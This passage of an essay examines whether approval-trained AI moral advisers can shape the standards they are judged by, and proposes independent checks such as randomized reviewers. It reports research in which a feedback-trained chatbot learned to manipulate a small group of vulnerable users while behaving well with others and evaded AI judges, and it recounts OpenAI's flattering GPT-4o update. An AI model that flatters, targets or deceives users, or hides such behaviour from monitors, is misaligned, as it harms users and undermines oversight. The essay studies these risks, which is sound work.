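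There is less evidence that training for approval finds the second route. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. If they did it, they enjoyed it at first and rated the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made these users much more likely to go ahead. This is close to the panel example, with an action in place of a moral standard, but Williams and colleagues admit that the set-up is unrealistic. A language model played all the users, so the experiment shows that training can find this route when it raises ratings, but not how often it would raise ratings from real people.

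### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

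User approval then helped the update pass its review. The small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. The company's other tests also looked good, although none of those required for a launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that users complained about the released version. By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

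The company's own account shows that approval ratings can help to produce a fault and then help to hide it, though it doesn't show that the update changed anyone's moral views. The people who noticed the fault had something to compare the model with, such as flatterers they had known or the version they had used the week before. Someone whose first adviser was the flattering model would have had less to compare it with.

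In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery people come to regret. But it also means counting approval over many rounds, which favoured the adviser that changed its users in the panel example. Carroll and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a longer view exposes some bad influence but makes other influence worthwhile for the system.

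### Traditions also compete for assent

Institutions won approval by changing people's standards long before AI. From the late 1930s, De Beers's advertisements taught Americans to expect a diamond with a marriage proposal, and couples then judged rings by that expectation. A political party that is losing on the issues voters care about may try to make them care about different ones. If a church persuades parents to raise their children in the faith, more of the next generation will be members who think it is a good church.

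Selection for approval can happen without anyone planning it. If preachers copy the sermons that fill the pews, sermons that leave people wanting more of the same will spread, whether or not they are true. According to theories of cultural evolution, ideas in general become common because people like, remember and repeat them, and truth helps an idea only when it makes people more likely to do so. On this account, centuries of selection for assent produced the standards the panel brought to its January meeting. A critic can't reject the adviser's moral views just because they were selected for approval, since the same objection would discredit most of what the members learned at home.

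Traditions have also had to survive tests other than approval. A farming custom that ruins the harvest will die out even if the farmers love it, and a town where nobody keeps promises will find it hard to trade. These tests are crude, and many cruel customs have passed them, but they depend on what happens to people who live by a rule for years. A user who clicks thumbs-up a minute after reading advice about the sister does not yet know whether the family will ever speak to the patient again.

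### Written principles and AI graders

Developers also train on signals other than users' approval. OpenAI says it starts from written principles, its Model Spec, and uses ratings to help teach its models how to apply them. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in 2022, a model grades answers by written principles, and its grades replace some human ratings. Shapira and colleagues think their results support such methods, because a rule need not be biased toward agreement the way the raters are.

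*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that any training that asks people which answer is better builds in flattery, and that more data of the same kind can't remove it. It recommends rules about what a system must not do. The paper seems too pessimistic about ratings, since Shapira and colleagues found that corrections often earned more reward than agreement. Prohibitions are also harder to write for moral advice. A developer can forbid the adviser to invent statistics without taking a side in the sister's case, but a rule against revealing a patient's secrets would settle it, and so would a rule against letting a relative die unwarned.

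Written principles do weaken the link with approval. If the panel's adviser has to follow a principle about confidentiality, the members' ratings alone can't train that principle away, and outsiders can read it and object to it. But phrases such as "a serious risk to others" have to be interpreted, and if a model does the grading, its interpretation comes from its own training. The grader may be an earlier version of the adviser, or a model trained on much the same text and ratings. If both models give privacy too little weight, the grader will pass the mistake every time. The panel at least had two members who already disagreed with the other seven in January.

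Williams and colleagues tried using AI judges to remove bad conversations from the training data. This helped in some cases, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation that the judges missed. Circularity can also enter through the people who give feedback. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways of influencing their preferences to fit the assumptions of the training method. There may be good reasons to do this, much as an exam board trains its markers, but the raters' agreement with the method is then weaker evidence that the method is right.

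### What an AI adviser adds

One remaining difference from traditions is how precisely an AI company can measure approval. Individual reactions are a poor guide. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on the feedback in users' conversations improved a model's results on one test but not on a harder one. But a large number of poor signals can still reveal small differences. If 70 per cent of users approve of one version of an adviser and 71 per cent approve of another, about 33,000 ratings of each will usually be enough to detect the difference. A company with hundreds of millions of users could detect it, which a preacher with a congregation of 200 never could.

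This precision can make approval almost worthless as evidence even if nobody's standards change. The uninfluenced panel approves 80 per cent of sound advisers and 20 per cent of unsound ones, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose a developer whose advisers are all unsound tries ten of them on the panel. If the panel's mistakes are independent, it has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, chance of approving at least one. With ten sound advisers, at least one approval is almost certain. If the developer releases one that the panel approved, and the hospital group hears only about that one, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.1. A church also keeps the doctrines that people accept, but it cannot test ten of them in a month, as a developer can.

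*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that advertising and propaganda have to appeal broadly, whereas a personalized system could find the arguments that work best on one person. It calls the gradual replacement of a user's wishes with the system's own aims "preference laundering". A mother or a confessor can do this too, and often knows the person better, but neither can do it to millions of people at once, or choose from a few typed sentences whom to charm and whom to be honest with. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to do something similar. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, it gave those users that encouragement and behaved well with everyone else, so a reviewer who was not among the 2 per cent would have seen nothing wrong.

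The most important difference is that developers can retrain one system on feedback from a great many people. When a congregation flatters its preacher, that preacher may get worse, but the one in the next town does not. If thousands of panels reward the same adviser for undervaluing privacy, the next version may undervalue it everywhere, and that feedback could move a population past the lock-in threshold. Central control also let OpenAI withdraw its flattering model from everyone in about a day, faster than any church could abandon a bad doctrine. Such control makes errors easier to undo once somebody has found them, but approval ratings are a poor way to find them.

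Tailoring can limit this kind of spread. *UPSHIFT* (2026) describes a way to adjust a model's answers to one user using that user's past corrections, without retraining the model or pooling the feedback with anyone else's. If the panel's adviser worked like this, the members' corrections could spoil the advice they receive without affecting the advice given to the other ten hospitals. Those hospitals would lose that protection if the developer also pooled everyone's ratings.

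## How an adviser could be checked by judgment it did not shape

Approval ratings are a poor way to find an adviser's errors, partly because the people who give them may have taken their standards from the adviser. If this is what makes AI-induced circularity worse than the ordinary kind, the hospital group could reduce the difference by getting some judgments that the adviser did not shape. Courts, journals and churches have long used independent judgments to check people, and researchers have tried some similar methods with AI.

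### Judgments recorded in advance

The easiest check is a record of the members' earlier judgments. The forty cases that test the members' consistency would also provide this record if each member wrote down her answers and reasons before anyone on the panel opened the adviser in January. Police officers similarly take a statement from each witness before the witnesses talk to one another.

Comparing each member's January and December answers would show how far her views had changed, but not why. She might have spent the year consulting the adviser and also watched a sister die who had not been warned, and either could have changed her views. The comparison would also cover only the questions asked in January.

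A record started after the members began using the adviser would be less useful. The hospital group might ask them to write down their view of each case before reading the advice, so that they couldn't copy it. But by the summer their views might already reflect hundreds of earlier answers, much as Glickman and Sharot's participants grew more biased about faces even though they always answered first.

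### Reviewers who have not used the adviser

Courts sometimes sequester jurors, keeping them away from news and gossip until they reach a verdict. The jurors in O. J. Simpson's murder trial spent nearly nine months of 1995 in a hotel for this reason. More often, a judge with a personal connection to a case recuses herself and a colleague takes over. Recusal is much less burdensome, but it works only if somebody else is available. If every panel member who had consulted the adviser stepped aside, nobody would be left, so the hospital group would have to find reviewers elsewhere.

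These outsiders could say whether the adviser's answers look sound to people it has not taught. But people who have avoided AI advice may be unusual. Some will distrust machines and reject good answers, and others will know little about the cases. If they disagree with the panel, the reason might be these traits rather than the adviser's influence on the panel.

Philosophers have a similar problem with their own theories. In reflective equilibrium, judgments about cases are supposed to test principles. But a philosopher who has long defended a principle may judge every case by it without noticing, so her judgments give it no independent support. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective equilibrium: individual or public?*, proposes that philosophers take their judgments about cases from the public, because the public's judgments are "untainted by principled commitments". The philosopher still does the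 reflecting and may overrule the public, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the view, one who always does so is probably not using the method in earnest.

Baderin's argument requires only that the public formed its judgments in a different way from philosophers, not that it is wiser. The hospital group could ask patients and their relatives about the sister and expect the panel to explain any disagreement. One difficulty, which the encyclopedia mentions, is that principles and judgments are supposed to adjust to each other. The panel can revise its own judgments as it reflects, but it can only accept a patient's judgment or set it aside. The people consulted may also not be typical. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, notes that a related proposal, in which philosophers discuss their theories with members of the public, may not be representative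 or systematic.

Researchers have already used outsiders to study AI's influence. Jakesch and colleagues had 500 independent judges identify the opinions expressed in posts that people wrote with a biased assistant, but the judges did not assess whether those opinions were right. Cheng and colleagues came closer to a moral review when they compared AI systems' verdicts on personal quarrels with the votes of Reddit users. They acknowledge that the human judgments probably reflect American norms and do not present them as a standard for every AI system.

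### Assigning the adviser at random

The hospital group could avoid the problem of unusual outsiders by choosing at random who uses the adviser, as medical researchers do when they test new drugs. It might recruit 400 doctors and nurses, give 200 of them the adviser for a year, and then ask all 400 to review its answers. This would be slow and expensive, and the other 200 would miss any benefit the adviser brings.

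Both groups should also review the answers without knowing who wrote them, with some answers by people mixed in. This would prevent reviewers from approving an answer out of loyalty to the adviser, much as journals hide authors' names from referees so that reputation does not sway the verdict. But reviewers who had absorbed the adviser's view of privacy could still favor answers that express it.

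Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared exposed and unexposed reviewers on a task unrelated to morality. They hired 410 people to mark themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family, in excerpts from community conversations. Some worked unaided and others saw labels that a language model had suggested. Five people read each excerpt. The table shows how many of GPT-4's suggested labels people also chose for the main set of conversations, by how many of the five had to agree.

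| People who had to agree | Working unaided | Shown GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against the majority's labels on a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the unaided majority and 0.79 against a majority that had seen them as suggestions. Carelessness does not seem to explain the difference, since people who saw suggestions took no less time and failed about as many attention checks as people who did not. They also felt more confident in their work.

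The participants were online workers doing an unfamiliar task for half an hour, and Schroeder and colleagues think experts might resist the suggestions better. The task had no agreed right answers, so the suggestions may also have improved some labels. But the study shows how much a system's measured quality can depend on whether its reviewers see its work before they decide.

### What a gap of 25 points means

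Suppose that in the hospital group's trial, 85 per cent of the reviewers who used the adviser approve it, compared with 60 per cent of those who did not. Because reviewers were assigned at random, the 25-point gap estimates how much the adviser has influenced its own approval. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The gap is a net figure. If using the adviser discouraged nobody from approving, then 25 in every 100 reviewers approve only because they used it. But it may have discouraged as many as 15 in 100 who would otherwise have approved, and in that case 40 in 100 approve only because they used it.

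The trial also gives a rough value for s, the probability that a reviewer merely echoes the adviser, on which the charge of self-review largely depends. If each exposed reviewer either echoes the adviser's approval of itself or judges as she would have without it, then 0.85 = s + 0.6(1 − s), and s is about 0.63. The hospital group could test the parity reply by having a third group of staff consult an experienced human ethicist for the year and then review her advice. If approval of her advice also rose from 60 to 85 per cent, the adviser would be no worse than she is in this respect.

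These figures don't show whether the adviser taught the reviewers or misled them. A year with it may have helped 25 more people in every hundred recognize good advice if the adviser is sound, or led them to drop a correct objection if it is unsound. Both cases count as echoing in the calculation of s.

The hospital group could ask some of the unexposed reviewers to read the adviser's case and others to read the case against it in a single sitting, as in the experiment with two hundred doctors. If approval rises to 80 per cent in the first group and stays near 60 per cent in the second, most of the gap probably comes from reasons that people can weigh for themselves. If approval changes in neither group, the gap may come from a year of repetition or from an understanding that takes a year to acquire.

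### A second adviser, and the best opposing case

The hospital group could put the forty cases to a second AI adviser from a different company, which would take an afternoon and cost very little. The comparison would show where the two advisers differ, but models from different companies can share mistakes. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, Llama, a model made by Meta, scored 0.44 when graded against unaided people and 0.62 when graded against GPT-4. A second model would therefore be a more lenient check than a person, so its agreement would count for less, although a disagreement might still be worth following up.

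The hospital group could also tell its members how much of their view came from the adviser and see whether they still hold it. Those who drop the view were probably relying on the adviser's authority, but those who keep it may have good reasons or may not have been affected by the disclosure. Disclosure did not help in the experiments with biased autocomplete. Schroeder and colleagues' workers who saw a note that their suggestions came from AI agreed with the suggestions about as often as the others did.

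A harder test is to make the members answer the best case against their view. Courts do this through cross-examination, and from 1587 the Catholic Church appointed an official, popularly called the devil's advocate, to argue against proposed saints. The panel's adviser should not write the opposing case, because it may leave out the considerations it undervalues. Moral philosophers might do this better. Mintz-Woo argues that they can be experts at working out what follows from rival moral positions even if they are no better than anyone else at knowing which position is true. A philosopher might point out that if doctors may break a confidence to prevent a death, they may also have to tell a bus company that one of its drivers has fainting fits. Members who understood the principle could accept that consequence or explain why the case is different, which would be hard for members who had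 only learned to say "tell the sister".

This test takes a lot of expert time, and it has the same weakness as the advice it is meant to check. People often agree with whatever argument they have just read, so a member who gives up her view after hearing the philosopher may only be deferring to the philosopher instead of the adviser. It would help to ask her again a month later.

### The baseline is inherited too

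A defender of parity can object that all these checks favour existing moral standards. The unexposed reviewers got their standards from families, schools and hospitals, and nothing guarantees that those standards are correct. Suppose that in 1790 someone had given half the adults in an English town the autobiography of Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved as a child, and that a year later 85 per cent of the readers and 60 per cent of the others condemned the slave trade, again a gap of 25 points. Anyone who used the non-readers as the baseline would have mistaken moral progress for contamination.

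This is a serious objection to using unexposed reviewers to judge exposed ones. Bernard Williams's principle does not resolve it, because anyone who discounts what an adviser instilled should also discount what a church or a school instilled. Philosophers also disagree about whether people's initial views deserve special weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Catherine Elgin, who gives initial convictions a presumption in their favour, with Michael DePaul, who gives them none and allows that a person may reasonably undergo a moral conversion. On DePaul's view, the members' January judgments have no more authority than their December ones.

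But a baseline can be useful without having any special authority. Suppose the exposed and unexposed reviewers each misjudge 10 per cent of the adviser's forty answers, and their mistakes are independent. They will then disagree about roughly seven answers, which will include, on average, 3.6 of the exposed reviewers' four mistakes. The hospital group can therefore find most of those mistakes by re-examining seven answers instead of forty, even though the unexposed reviewers are no more accurate than the exposed ones. If the unexposed reviewers misjudged 30 per cent, the groups would disagree about 14 answers, which would include about 70 per cent of the exposed reviewers' mistakes. Re-examining those answers would take longer and find fewer mistakes, but it would still be worth doing.

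Disagreement with an adviser can show people where to look for faults, as it did in work by Cheng and colleagues. Reddit voters are not moral authorities, but their disagreement with the AI systems revealed how often the systems took the user's side. Cheng and colleagues then compared flattering replies with more critical ones and found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's perspective, a fault people can recognize whatever they think of Reddit.

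Similarly, an observer in 1790 who noticed the gap could have asked what the readers knew that their neighbours did not. The readers would have known much more about slave ships, and that would have counted in their favour. The panel might find that its members had learned how treatable the disease is, or only that they had stopped thinking about why a patient might fear her family.

This does not fully answer someone who thinks AI-induced circularity is no worse than the ordinary kind, because the method finds only mistakes that one group makes and the other doesn't. If both groups inherited the same prejudice and the adviser didn't change it, they will agree, and nobody will look for the mistake. In that case AI-induced circularity is no worse, because the mistake predates the adviser.

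### When nobody unexposed is left

These checks depend on finding people whom the adviser has not influenced, and that may become difficult. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem when it studied how much AI speeds up programmers. The study required developers to do some of their work without AI, and a growing number declined to take part for that reason. METR thinks this probably made the speed-up look smaller than it was. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and METR concluded that the new data were unreliable. A trial of moral advice could underestimate the adviser's influence in the same way, because the people it influences most may be the least willing to spend a year without it.

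People can also pick up the adviser's views without using it. The unexposed reviewers talk with the exposed ones at lunch and read guidelines that colleagues drafted with the adviser's help. If half of the adviser's influence reaches them in these ways, their approval rises from 60 to 72.5 per cent and the gap shrinks to 12.5 points. If all of it reaches them, both groups approve at 85 per cent, so the trial would find no influence even though the adviser had fully influenced both groups.

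The hospital group could still randomly assign people to different advisers, or to an old and a new version of one adviser, and measure how their judgments differ. This would not reveal a bias that all the advisers share. The group could also ask people to stop using the adviser for several months, since the effects of a single persuasive conversation mostly fade in that time. But someone who formed her first views about medical secrets with an adviser would have no earlier views to return to.

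Old surveys, court judgments and case notes would preserve what people thought before they had AI advice, but nobody can ask those people about a new treatment. A developer could train a model only on such records and ask it about new cases, but it would be hard to tell whether its answers matched what those people would have said.

Keeping some people unexposed from the start would be more reliable. A hospital group could pay a small, randomly chosen part of its staff to decide cases without AI advice for a few years at a time, and replace them as they left. They would still hear the adviser's views from colleagues, and withholding the adviser from them would be hard to justify if it clearly improved patient care. Setting up such a group and recording what the rest of the staff think are much easier before most of the staff have used an adviser.
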